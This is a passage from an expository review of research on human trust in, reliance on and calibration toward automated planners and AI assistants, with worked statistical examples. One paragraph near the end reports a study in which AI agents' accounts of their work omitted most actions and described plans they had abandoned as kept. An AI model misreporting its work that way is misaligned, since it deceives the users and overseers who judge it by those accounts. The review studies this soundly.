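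Researchers could ask operators in advance for only part of a plan, such as which area to search first, and compare it with the planner's proposal. They could also have other operators plan the same missions unaided. That would show how well people do without the planner, but not what a particular operator would have done on a particular mission.

### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong plans

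Operator B did worse than someone who accepted every plan, which suggests under-reliance, but also accepted 18 of 20 flawed plans, which suggests over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed the same contradiction in published experiments. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it.

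They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the person's own recommendation is different:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final choice} = \text{AI's recommendation} \mid \text{AI's and person's recommendations differ}).$$

They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the two recommendations. In the example, the result is the number of missions out of 100 that end up with a sound plan, assuming an operator who rejects the planner's proposal uses the draft.

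| Quantity | How to obtain it | Missions with a sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $R_0$ | Always follow the planner or always use the draft, whichever does better overall | 80 |
| Benchmark, $R$ | Choose the better plan every time | 93 |
| Benchmark at the operator's own reliance level, $R_m$ | Follow the planner as often as the operator did, but on the best occasions | 90 |
| Actual result, $B$ | Count the operator's results | A: 86, B: 74 |

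In the example, the planner's plan and the draft differ in quality on 43 missions. An ideal decision-maker would follow the planner on the 30 where its plan is sound, a reliance level of 70%. Operators A and B both followed it on 33, or 77%, so both over-relied slightly. Someone who had to follow the planner 33 times would do best by picking all 30 sound plans and three flawed ones, which gives 90.

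Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two losses, each expressed as a fraction of the most that combining person and AI could have gained:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}.$$

The reliance loss is 3/13, or 0.23, for both operators. The discrimination loss is 4/13, or 0.31, for Operator A and 16/13, or 1.23, for Operator B. The whole gap between the operators therefore comes from which plans they accepted, and telling Operator B to trust the planner a little less would not address it.

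Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

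A second reanalysis shows why the possible gain is worth calculating first. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was consistently better than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding human judgement to the AI's, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding good teamwork. In a third experiment, on the risk that defendants would be re-arrested, people did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. A log of accepted and rejected plans may similarly leave out some of what operators know.

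It is easy to set the benchmark too high. Reaching 93 would require somebody to tell from the available information which plan was better, but some flaws cannot be detected until the mission is under way. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic ones. A planner's neglect of the Thursday street market is systematic, so a driver can learn to catch it. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever of the planner and the operator was right more often. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes in the data as if an ideal decision-maker could have known them. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version that grouped similar cases.

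This division would limit what trust could achieve even if trust completely governed behaviour. Trust is an attitude to the planner as a whole, so changing it might make an operator more or less willing to accept plans in general, but it would not help the operator work out which of today's plans has overlooked the market.

### Whether people who trust more also accept more

The second step in getting from a trust rating to a claim about results was to assume that trust governs reliance. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

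Patton's dissertation from the year before contains a similar review, with a mean correlation of 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The dissertation lists 25 correlations, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from only six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anything from weakly negative to nearly perfect and positive.

The mean is only approximate. The dissertation gives it elsewhere as 0.13, and weighting the 25 correlations by number of participants gives about 0.16. A 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues accounts for half of that weight, and without it the weighted mean falls to 0.10. All these figures are low. If ratings correlate with reliance at 0.15, and reliance correlates with results at 0.7, as assumed earlier, ratings would account for only about 1% of the variation in results, not 12%.

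Noisy measurement explains part of the weakness, because random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. Suppose a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and an acceptance rate based on a few decisions has a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.22 would then appear as

$$0.22 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.15.$$

So better measurement would probably raise the figure without making the relation strong.

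Some individual studies find a stronger correlation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's "subjective reliance" on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations. A higher correlation is to be expected here because the questionnaire covered intentions as well as trust, and a stated intention to rely on a system is closer to the act than a general feeling of trust. Even so, the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in following recommendations.

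Patton also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of −0.31 in studies that tracked eye movements. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. For a planner, a researcher could record how long operators inspect a proposal before accepting it. But the average comes from three correlations in two studies with 41 people in total, and operators also look at the automation less when they are busy.

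Ranes and colleagues tested the link with professionals. Seventeen Army aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average, each completed four five-minute trials on a simulator. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications all at once, and they could hand any of these tasks to automation. When performance dropped, a prompt suggested using the automation. Before the trials, the aviators answered questions about their general tendency to trust automation, which the researchers call trait trust. After each trial, they filled in the Jian checklist to measure state trust, their trust in this automation at that point.

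Neither kind of trust significantly predicted delegation, compliance or time under automatic control. The kind of task predicted delegation much better. Over the 68 trials, aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Workload predicted compliance, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

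The study by Ranes and colleagues, with 17 participants, was too small to establish their conclusion that there was no relationship between reported trust and use of the automation. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.15, a study of this size would detect it less than one time in ten, and detecting it four times in five would take about 350 people. The null result is what one would expect if trust had either no effect or the weak effect that Patton found, and the study could have missed even a moderate effect.

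The repeated trials give some information about how each aviator changed, but they don't increase the number of aviators. Ranes and colleagues also report p-values for the trust measures without effect estimates, so readers can't tell whether the effects were near zero or merely uncertain. The study makes a very strong relation unlikely, at least for this simulator. Its positive findings about task and workload are more informative than the null result.

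### Differences between people and changes within a person

Trust can still depend on how good the automation is when the correlation across people is low. Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied reliability, meaning how often the automation was right. As reliability rose, trust ratings and dependence both clearly rose. Ratings rose twice as fast, though the exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of decisions.

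Three more invented operators show how both findings can be true. Each works with a weaker planner, then a better one, and rates their trust in each from 0 to 100.

| Operator | Trust in weaker planner | Acceptance | Trust in better planner | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 70% | 50 | 80% |
| D | 50 | 80% | 70 | 90% |
| E | 70 | 70% | 90 | 80% |

With the better planner, every operator's trust rises by 20 points and acceptance by ten, so the two are perfectly correlated within each person. Across the three operators, however, the correlation between trust and acceptance is exactly zero for each planner. Operator E, for example, trusts both planners far more than Operator C does but accepts the same share of plans.

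People's trust ratings may differ because they use the scale differently or because some people are more trusting in general. Whether they accept a plan may depend on other things, such as how much time they have or how sure they are of their own plans. These differences are larger than the effect of a better planner, so they hide that effect in any comparison between people.

Mixing the two kinds of comparison can mislead. Pooling all six pairs of numbers from the table would give a correlation of 0.38, even though trust ratings don't predict who accepts more plans from either planner. A study that pools people who used good and bad automation may likewise report a sizable correlation that comes mostly from differences in the automation.

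Which comparison matters depends on the question. A supervisor who wants to find the operators most likely to approve a flawed plan needs the correlation across people, and low correlations mean that trust ratings are a poor way to identify them. A designer who wants to know whether people will use a new version of a planner more than the old one needs the change within people or the difference between group averages. In those comparisons, a rise in trust is some evidence that acceptance will rise too, though probably by less.

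When trust and acceptance rise together, operators may be accepting more plans because they notice the plans are better, not because they trust the planner more. Patton cites several studies whose statistical models were consistent with reliability affecting dependence partly through trust. Such models can't rule out that better performance raises trust and dependence separately. A stronger test would change trust without changing the planner's plans.

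The aviators also complicate the general pattern, because they used 70% accurate automation about as much as 90% accurate automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough to people managing four tasks, and that a wider gap in accuracy might have changed their behaviour.

### Workload, time pressure and lack of alternatives

High workload can lead operators to accept plans they distrust, as the hurried operator did with her schedule. If every operator accepts every plan because none has time to check, acceptance doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with trust ratings. A study of overloaded operators could therefore find no relation between trust and reliance, even if the same operators would act on their trust when they were less busy.

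The evidence on workload is more mixed than this argument suggests. Patton cites several studies in which people depended more on automation as tasks became harder, but also two that suggest the opposite. Three studies in the review varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour. The first found that a heavier load raised trust and compliance but lowered reliance in the alarm sense. The second found no effect on trust or reliance, although people watched the automation less. In the third, people under a heavier load watched the automation less and trusted it less, so their reduced monitoring can't have been a sign of greater trust. This is a problem for using eye movements to measure trust.

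Operators can face time pressure even when their workload is light. An operator with only one task may still have to accept a plan because the vehicle has to leave now. Keeping the current plan is also a decision, and it may be the worse one if that plan sends an aircraft towards a storm.

People may also rely on something they distrust because they have nothing better. One of the eight students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* thought AI was terrible at mathematics but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A dispatcher with hundreds of stops to order is in a similar position, because planning them all by hand is impractical. They might accept nearly every route and still give the planner a low trust rating.

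These cases suggest that trust may matter most where operators are free to choose, which could explain the low correlations. In a 2015 review that Patton discusses, Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, and when they can't judge how much the automation is helping. On this view, many experiments underestimate the importance of trust because the automation is always on and people have little time to work without it.

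Patton's own experiments give the reply some support. In one, people managed a simulated warehouse and could choose whether to use automation; in two others, they looked for hostile ships. People used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Trust therefore seemed to matter in comparison with self-confidence, which a trust questionnaire alone doesn't measure.

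However, Patton's list of correlations does not show that trust predicts behaviour better where people are free to choose. Six of the 25 correlations concern the use of automation, mostly from experiments where people chose whether to turn it on. These six range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average about 0.04 when weighted by number of participants. The samples had between six and 23 people, so this average is far too imprecise to refute the reply. The aviators could also switch the automation on and off, and their trust ratings didn't predict what they did, although that sample was small too.

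Operators are free to refuse a planner's plan only if they have time to examine it and a workable alternative. Researchers could test whether this limits how well trust ratings predict acceptance by giving the same operators the same plans under two conditions, one with time to edit and a workable alternative, the other with neither. If it does, the ratings should predict acceptance better in the first condition.

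## Calibrated trust: whether ratings follow plan quality and mission results

Even if operators always acted on their trust, researchers would still need to know whether that trust matched the quality of the planner's plans, and whether a closer match improved mission results.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and ability in three ways. Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the planner can do. Overtrust is too much trust for the planner's ability, and undertrust is too little. Resolution is how precisely trust follows changes in ability. Specificity is how much trust varies between the planner's functions or between situations. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes specificity mainly as dependence on context.

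Suppose three operators work first with a planner whose plans are sound 60% of the time, then with one whose plans are sound 90% of the time. They rate their trust in each from 0 to 100.

| Operator | Trust in the 60% planner | Trust in the 90% planner | Change in trust per point of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 90 | 1.0 |
| G | 85 | 90 | 0.17 |
| H | 30 | 60 | 1.0 |

Operator F is well calibrated with both planners. Operator G trusts the better planner the right amount but overtrusts the weaker one, so G's resolution is poor. Operator H's trust reflects the full difference between the planners, so H's resolution is good, but H undertrusts both by 30 points.

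These ratings don't measure specificity. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the planner tracked targets well, but its searching could have been much better. An operator with high functional specificity would have let it track and monitored its searching. An overall rating would blur this difference between functions. It would also blur differences between situations, as with the van driver who doubts the route planner only on Thursdays.

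The example also assumes that a trust rating of 60 means "sound 60% of the time", but no questionnaire guarantees that people use the scale this way. In the picture experiment, the score people gave an aid depended heavily on the instrument used to measure trust. Resolution is easier to study than calibration, because a researcher only has to see how ratings change when the planner improves. To measure calibration, the researcher has to put trust and ability on the same scale, for instance by asking whether operators trust a particular plan and then checking whether it is sound.

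*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still uses a single overall self-report of trust, even though calibration is a relation between trust and the AI's ability. Other researchers instead count how often people follow the AI. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two ideas are distinct. This makes it impossible to find out whether one leads to the other.

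### Changing trust without changing the planner

A correlation between trust and results is hard to interpret because good results also raise trust. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) tried to change operators' trust without changing the planner.

The operators, 48 students and researchers at MIT, each ran two simulated 20-minute missions. The missions were like those in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, with four unmanned vehicles and ten hidden targets. After training, a third of the operators read six favourable quotations from people who had used the same planner in an earlier experiment and found it fast, intuitive and smart. Another third read six complaints, for example that the planner made poor decisions. The rest read nothing. Every two minutes during a mission, a small window appeared in which operators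 rated, from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing and how much they trusted the planner.

Clare ran one mission with an "obedient human", a passive stand-in for the operator like the one Cummings and colleagues had used, to see what the planner could do without guidance. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the area. The 48 operators averaged 63.0% and beat the obedient human in 80 of their 96 missions, and the best mission reached 85.0%. Complete trust in the planner's searching would therefore have been overtrust. The baseline is rough because it comes from one mission and because the command centre told the real operators to add some of their search tasks. Intervening also had risks, since operators covered less ground than the obedient human in the other 16 missions.

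Operators who had read the favourable quotations gave trust ratings 13.8% higher than the control group's before the missions and 14.9% higher during them. The complaints did not lower trust significantly below the control group's. By the end of the experiment, the three groups no longer differed significantly on the Jian checklist, so the effect of the quotations seems to have worn off as operators gained experience of their own.

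But the extra trust made no detectable difference to the area searched (p = 0.98).

The groups did differ in how often operators destroyed a target by mistake, either because it was friendly or because the rules did not yet permit an attack. This happened in 11 of the 32 missions run by operators who had read complaints, against 3 of 64 in the other two groups. Clare's preferred explanation is that the operators who had read complaints had less attention to spare and missed or misread the rules. They were 61% slower than the favourably primed group to answer one message and 46% slower to answer another, though three similar measures showed no significant difference.

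The trust ratings only weakly support the conclusion that low trust is dangerous. Operators who had read complaints reported about as much trust as the control group, yet made far more of these mistakes. Something other than rated trust, such as irritation or distraction, must account for much of the difference. Also, the 11 missions may come from as few as six people, and two missions by the same operator are not independent.

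Clare also tried to influence what operators expected. A graph showed the area covered so far next to a reference line, which operators took to be the average of previous users. Half of them saw an easy line, which came from poor missions and ended at 53.2%, and the other half saw a demanding line, which came from the best missions and ended at 76.6%. Expectations fell among operators with the demanding line, although it was meant to raise them, make operators dissatisfied with the planner and lead them to intervene more often. After each mission, these operators' confidence in their own performance was 30% lower than that of operators with the easy line, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the easy-line group. Neither trust in the planner nor the area searched differed significantly between the groups.

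So confidence changed a lot, with no detectable change in results. The line may not fully explain the drop in confidence, however, because the group with the easy line happened to include keener video game players, who tended to think their missions were going better.

In one of each operator's two missions, the graph lagged by 120 seconds. The delay did not significantly affect the area searched either, but operators correctly reclassified 52.6% of the unknown targets they had found, compared with 71.4% without the delay. Performance can change on one measure and not on another, so a finding that trust "does not affect performance" applies only to what the researchers measured.

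### The frequent gamers

Eighteen of the operators played computer or video games at least once a week. Among these gamers, the five who had read complaints covered 66.0% of the area on average. The six who had read favourable quotations covered 59.6%, but rated their trust 35% higher during the missions.

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) emphasise this result in their later journal report, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. They state in the abstract that priming changed operators' trust, "which had a substantial impact on system performance". For the full group of 48, however, the thesis shows no such impact on the area searched.

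The evidence is weak even for the gamers. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and the test treated 22 missions by 11 people as independent. Clare looked at gamers separately only after noticing that they used the interface faster and were unevenly split by chance between the two reference lines. Neither primed group differed significantly in area searched from the seven gamers who had read nothing, and the complaints did not significantly lower gamers' trust compared with reading nothing. The 10% difference could therefore reflect harm from the praise as much as benefit from the complaints.

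The gamers' behaviour did change as one would expect if trust mattered. Those who had read complaints asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks than those who had read praise. The quotations also shifted the trust ratings of the 30 people who played less often, but not their behaviour or their results. If extra trust doesn't make operators rely more on the planner and intervene less, it has no obvious way to affect how much ground the vehicles cover.

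Clare suggests that gamers may be more prone to overtrust automation, or that the complaints reminded them of their habit of manipulating software to get what they want. Testing these explanations would take a larger experiment designed to study gamers.

### Trust inside a feedback loop

Clare planned the experiment with a computer model in which trust both affects results and depends on them. The simulated map has 4,150 cells, and the model repeats the following cycle many times in a mission.

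1. The operator notices, after a delay, how fast the vehicles are covering new ground and compares this with what they expected. If $E$ is the expected speed and $P$ the perceived speed, the perceived performance gap is $(E-P)/E$. An operator who expects five new cells per second and perceives four has a gap of 20%.
2. The larger the gap, the less capable the planner seems. The impression worsens quickly as the gap grows from zero to 30%.
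3. Trust moves towards this impression, but slowly, because one bad minute doesn't undo an operator's opinion.
4. As trust falls, the operator adds search tasks and requests new schedules more often.
5. These interventions change how fast the vehicles cover new ground, which the operator notices in turn.

Two other processes limit the loop. Operators' expectations drift towards what they see, so the gap can close without the search improving. And when operators are busy more than 70% of the time, their interventions become less useful. The model therefore predicts poor results when operators have so little trust that they overload themselves, or so much that they hardly intervene.

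If $U$ is the number of cells that remain unsearched and $h$ is the speed that the operator's interventions add, then

$$\text{cells newly searched per second} = \frac{U}{4150}\,(2.9 + h).$$

The figure 2.9 is the vehicles' search speed without human guidance, which Clare estimated from the obedient human's mission. With $h = 0$, the share of the map searched after 1,200 seconds is

$$1 - e^{-2.9 \times 1200/4150} \approx 0.57,$$

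close to the 56.2% that the obedient human achieved. To reach the operators' average of 63.0%, $h$ has to be about 0.54. On this reckoning, a typical operator sped up the search by nearly a fifth.

The equation also illustrates a problem with judging a planner by its results. Even if the planner doesn't change, the rate of new coverage falls from 2.9 cells per second at the start to about 1.25 at the end, because less unsearched ground is left. An operator who expected steady progress would see results fall further and further behind expectations, and would lose trust in a planner that was no worse than before. Trust did fall during the real missions. Some operators had noticed real faults, such as vehicles heading for ground already searched, but the natural slowdown may also have contributed. Trust can therefore fall towards the "right" level without operators understanding the planner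 any better.

In the 17 best missions, which covered an average of 75.6% of the area, operators' trust stayed roughly level. In the 15 worst, which averaged 49.6%, it started higher and fell. Clare reads this difference as evidence that operators came to understand the planner's limits, which the successful ones perhaps saw early and the others too late. But average trust over the whole mission did not differ significantly between the two groups, and trust could also have fallen in the worst missions because operators were reacting to the poor results.

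Clare assumed that complaints would lower initial trust by 23% and praise would raise it by 12%. With these assumptions, the model predicted coverage of 68.6% after complaints, 62.7% after neither and 60.3% after praise. The averages for gamers were close to these predictions, but across all 48 operators the predicted difference of about eight points between complaints and praise did not appear. If results in each group of 16 varied about as much as the gamers' did, the experiment could have missed a true difference of a few points, but probably not one of eight. The predicted difference may have failed to appear partly because complaints did not lower trust as Clare had assumed.

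In the model, the best initial trust is between 25 and 50%. Clare concedes that this range "does not have any practical real-world meaning". The range depends on how the model converts trust into interventions and on the planner's search being imperfect. If nobody could improve on the planner, the best policy would be not to intervene.

*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) applied an earlier version of the model to simulated search and rescue. Pairs of operators watched the cameras of 24 robots in a damaged building and marked the positions of victims. The robots planned their own paths, but an operator could take manual control of any of them. Operators who rarely took control found the fewest victims. Those who used manual control the most felt more time pressure than moderate users but found no more victims.

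This pattern fits the idea that both too much trust and too little are harmful, but participants did not rate their trust. Gao and colleagues inferred it from behaviour and from interviews, in which many participants complained that the robots kept returning to places they had already explored. Participants also spent more time on manual control in later trials. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of lost trust, though participants may also have become better at driving the robots.

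The model reproduced the average number of victims found by each of three groups to within 2.3%. Gao and colleagues set initial trust at 95% for the group that rarely took control, 60% for the middle group and 15% for the group that took control most often. They also let trust change at different speeds. Because they chose these values to fit the groups' behaviour, the good fit shows only that differences in trust could have produced the results. Differences in skill or willingness to work hard might also have produced them.

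### Trust that follows accuracy without improving the plan

The planners in these experiments were equally good for everyone, but *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) varied the planner's quality. In that study, 247 people recruited online received four maps of delivery regions showing the revenue available in each. On each map, a different simulated planner proposed where to send a fleet of trucks. The proposals earned 100, 80, 60 or 40% of the best possible revenue, and participants could change them before rating their trust in the planner.

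Participants trusted the perfect planner significantly more than the 40% planner, and when they ranked the planners, those they trusted most tended to be more accurate than those they ranked lowest. But the planner's accuracy explained only 1.5 to 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the map (correlations of about 0.12 to 0.25). Some of the remaining variation must come from people using the rating scale differently.

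Final plans were significantly better with the perfect planner than with any of the others. Frame and colleagues conclude that people anchored on the flawed proposals, staying too close to them even when they distrusted the planner. If so, calibrated trust does not protect against a bad plan. An operator might rate the planner 2 out of 7, change one truck and leave three other mistakes in place.

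The experiment can't quite establish anchoring, because nobody planned the routes without help. A participant with the perfect planner only had to accept its proposal, while one with a flawed planner had to find a better solution, so their results would differ even without anchoring. Participants also did not simply copy the proposals, since the planner's accuracy explained less than 4% of the variation in their results on every map, and the relation was not statistically significant on the last two. The study does show that noticing a planner's weakness and repairing its plan are separate skills.

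High trust ratings did not indicate good work. Participants who said they knew a lot about route planning trusted the planners more (a correlation of 0.23) and produced worse plans (−0.23). They may have been overconfident, as Frame and colleagues' interpretation implies. Alternatively, some online participants may have ticked high numbers on every question and put little work into the task, which would produce the same two correlations.

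### Plans that look right

He et al. came closer to measuring calibration because they asked people about individual plans. Their 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a now outdated language model, for six everyday tasks. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed and three were sound. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

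Experts marked each plan from 1 to 5. If $q$ is the mark, the calibrated-trust score for one decision is

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person trusts the plan and } q = 5,\\ 1 & \text{if the person does not trust the plan and } q < 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Average scores varied by task and experimental group, from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks with sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three with flawed plans.

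Most participants tended to trust plans whether they were sound or flawed. Judging by the scores, people in the two groups that could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the sound plans and about 87% of the flawed ones, so their trust barely distinguished between them. Someone who trusts every plan scores 1 on every sound plan and 0 on every flawed one, so higher scores on sound plans do not show that participants were better calibrated on them.

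Across all groups, trust in the plan correlated with plan quality at 0.056. With almost 1,500 decisions, this is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Even this small correlation may have little to do with people noticing flaws, because they trusted plans less when they perceived more risk, and the flawed plans all belonged to tasks they considered risky, such as repaying a credit card. The sound plans belonged to tasks such as setting an alarm. Adjusting for perceived risk, using the correlations that He and colleagues report, lowers the correlation between trust and quality to about 0.02.

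The figures below cover the 63 participants who could not change the plan or its execution. The trust percentages come from their calibrated-trust scores.

| Task | Experts' mark for the plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card repayment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
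| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The table shows a weakness in the score. Participants had to say whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the score compares their answers with the experts' marks. Participants who trusted the credit-card plan therefore got 0, although it worked 78% of the time, and those who trusted the plan for the trip to Japan got 1, although the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't meet the request. Participants' trust would still be poorly calibrated if it were compared with results, because the share who trusted the plan stayed between 79 and 94% while the share of correct results ranged from 0 to 98%.

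He and colleagues expected people to judge plans more critically if they could edit them. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but their trust was no better calibrated overall, and it was worse calibrated on the alarm task. Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from a mark of 2.0 to an average between 2.3 and 2.4. It lowered the average marks of all three sound plans, because some participants damaged them.

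Letting people approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out helped in one case, the trip to Japan, where they could reject the unsuitable itinerary. With approval of each action, 23% of the results were correct, compared with 6% when execution was automatic and people could not edit the plan, but most participants still missed the error.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. All of them had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that "the plans look nice". *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of how trust in AI changes during use, makes this explanation believable. Its participants' remarks showed that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable an answer seemed, even when its content was correct. But He and colleagues did not compare neat plans with untidy ones, so their explanation remains a guess.

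People may also not have checked very carefully. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of 192 users of language models, found that people often check answers that matter to their work or private lives but typically accept those about everyday or minor matters unchecked. The currency trades and repairs in He and colleagues' simulation sounded risky, but participants risked only missing a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result.

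### When people can see the errors

Trust followed correctness much more closely in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a small study in which thirty people judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. One planner was a classical program that searches systematically for the shortest correct plan, and its plans were always correct. Another was the language model GPT-4o, and half of the plans it supplied were correct. Participants saw two plans from each planner and rated their trust from 1 to 7, first after reading the plan and again after learning whether it was correct.

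| | Classical planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before learning whether the plan was right | 5.68 | 3.97 |
| Trust afterwards | 6.27 | 3.85 |
| Plans judged correctly, out of two | 1.76 | 1.52 |

Participants judged 76% of the language model's plans correctly, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every plan. In the study by He and colleagues, which also used equal numbers of sound and flawed plans, participants' calibrated-trust scores averaged 0.50, no better than if they had trusted every plan.

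Another version of the language-model planner came with an explanation of why the plan was right or wrong. Trust was no higher than without the explanation, but participants judged more plans correctly (1.76 out of two, against 1.52). With this planner, they decided whether to accept a plan after learning whether it was correct, so the experiment can't show that explanations help people find errors. The trust result is more informative because participants learned whether the plan was correct in both conditions, but with 30 people a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

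In the other version, participants could pick a step and have the language model rewrite the plan from there. Their trust afterwards averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the basic language model, and they judged slightly fewer plans correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant. If a larger study confirmed both, they would be a warning of misplaced trust, because the same model rewrote the plans and half of the plans were still wrong.

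Trust followed correctness here but not in He and colleagues' study, most likely because the errors here were easier to see. To check a plan for the robot, a person only has to keep track of where the robot and the balls are. If a step moves the robot out of room 1 when it is in room 3, the plan is wrong, however well it reads. The flaw in He and colleagues' currency plan was much less obvious. The plan put both trades in a single step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped a trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked complete to anyone who had forgotten it.

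The studies also differ in feedback. Chen and colleagues told participants after each plan whether it was right, so by the second plan from each planner they had some evidence of how good it was. Even the first rating in the table partly reflects this feedback, because it averages over both plans. The paper by He and colleagues does not mention telling participants whether plans were right, but participants did see the results of execution, and their trust in those results correlated somewhat better with plan quality (0.26).

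The studies also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in a planner on a seven-point scale, and each participant compared a perfect planner with one that failed half the time. The study by He and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer about single plans from one assistant. People might well learn that one planner is better than another without being able to tell which of its plans will fail. This seems to have been true of the truck-dispatch participants, who ranked the planners sensibly but often could not correct the flawed routes.

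An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same planner and independently varying how visible the flaws are and whether people learn the outcome. If visibility matters most, trust should follow quality from the first plan. If feedback matters most, people should at first trust good and bad plans alike and become more discerning with practice, at least about the planner as a whole.

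People can react strongly to errors they notice. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a study of AI assistants that act on their own initiative, a single badly judged intervention sharply reduced participants' trust. But users of today's AI agents may have little chance to notice errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with logs of their actions. The accounts mentioned about one action in eleven, whether or not the session had gone well. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its account shifted back towards that plan. A user who judges the agent by its account would therefore be most likely to think that it had kept to the plan when it had not.

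## Confidence in the plan and in one's own performance

Operators who can't pick out a flawed plan may still know roughly how well a mission went, or whether they could have planned it better themselves.

### Three judgements and how to score them

Researchers can measure confidence by asking operators how likely the plan is to be right, how good their finished work is, or how well they would have done without the planner. The answers can differ. For example, a van driver may be almost certain that today's route is right, think the week as a whole went badly, and believe they could never order 148 stops by hand.

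Each answer also needs its own check. A researcher can compare the first with the quality of the plan and the second with the result of the work. Checking the third, self-confidence, requires watching the operator do a comparable job unaided.

To score confidence in plans, researchers ask for it as a percentage, so that it has the same units as accuracy. Suppose an operator's confidence averages 80% over ten plans and six of the ten (60%) are sound. If $\bar c$ is mean confidence and $a$ is accuracy, her overconfidence is

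$$\bar c - a = 80 - 60 = 20 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A negative result would mean underconfidence. The score doesn't show whether she was more confident in the sound plans than in the flawed ones, an ability that researchers call discrimination. One way to measure it is to pair every sound plan with every flawed one and calculate the share of pairs in which the sound plan got the higher confidence rating, counting ties as half. This share is called the "area under the curve", or AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

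Two invented operators can have the same overconfidence and very different discrimination.

| | Operator J | Operator K |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six sound plans (%) | 80 for each | 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 75 |
| Confidence in the four flawed plans (%) | 80 for each | 90, 70, 60, 50 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 20 points |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

For Operator K there are 24 pairs of one flawed and one sound plan. Two sound plans were rated higher than the flawed plan rated 90 and two were rated the same, which adds up to 3 because a tie counts as half. All six sound plans were rated higher than each of the other three flawed plans, which adds 18. The AUC is therefore 21/24.

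If Operator K had time to re-examine four plans and chose the four she was least sure of, she would find three of the four flawed ones. Operator J would have to choose at random and would find 1.6 on average. Lowering every rating by 20 points would remove both operators' overconfidence, but it would not help Operator J find more flawed plans.

Confidence in finished work is easier to score, provided that operators estimate their result in the same units used to measure it. The score is the estimated result minus the actual one. For example, researchers can compare an operator's estimate that her vehicles searched 70% of the map with the percentage they actually searched. If operators instead rate their performance out of 5, researchers can compare the ratings between groups but can't tell whether any of them is too high.

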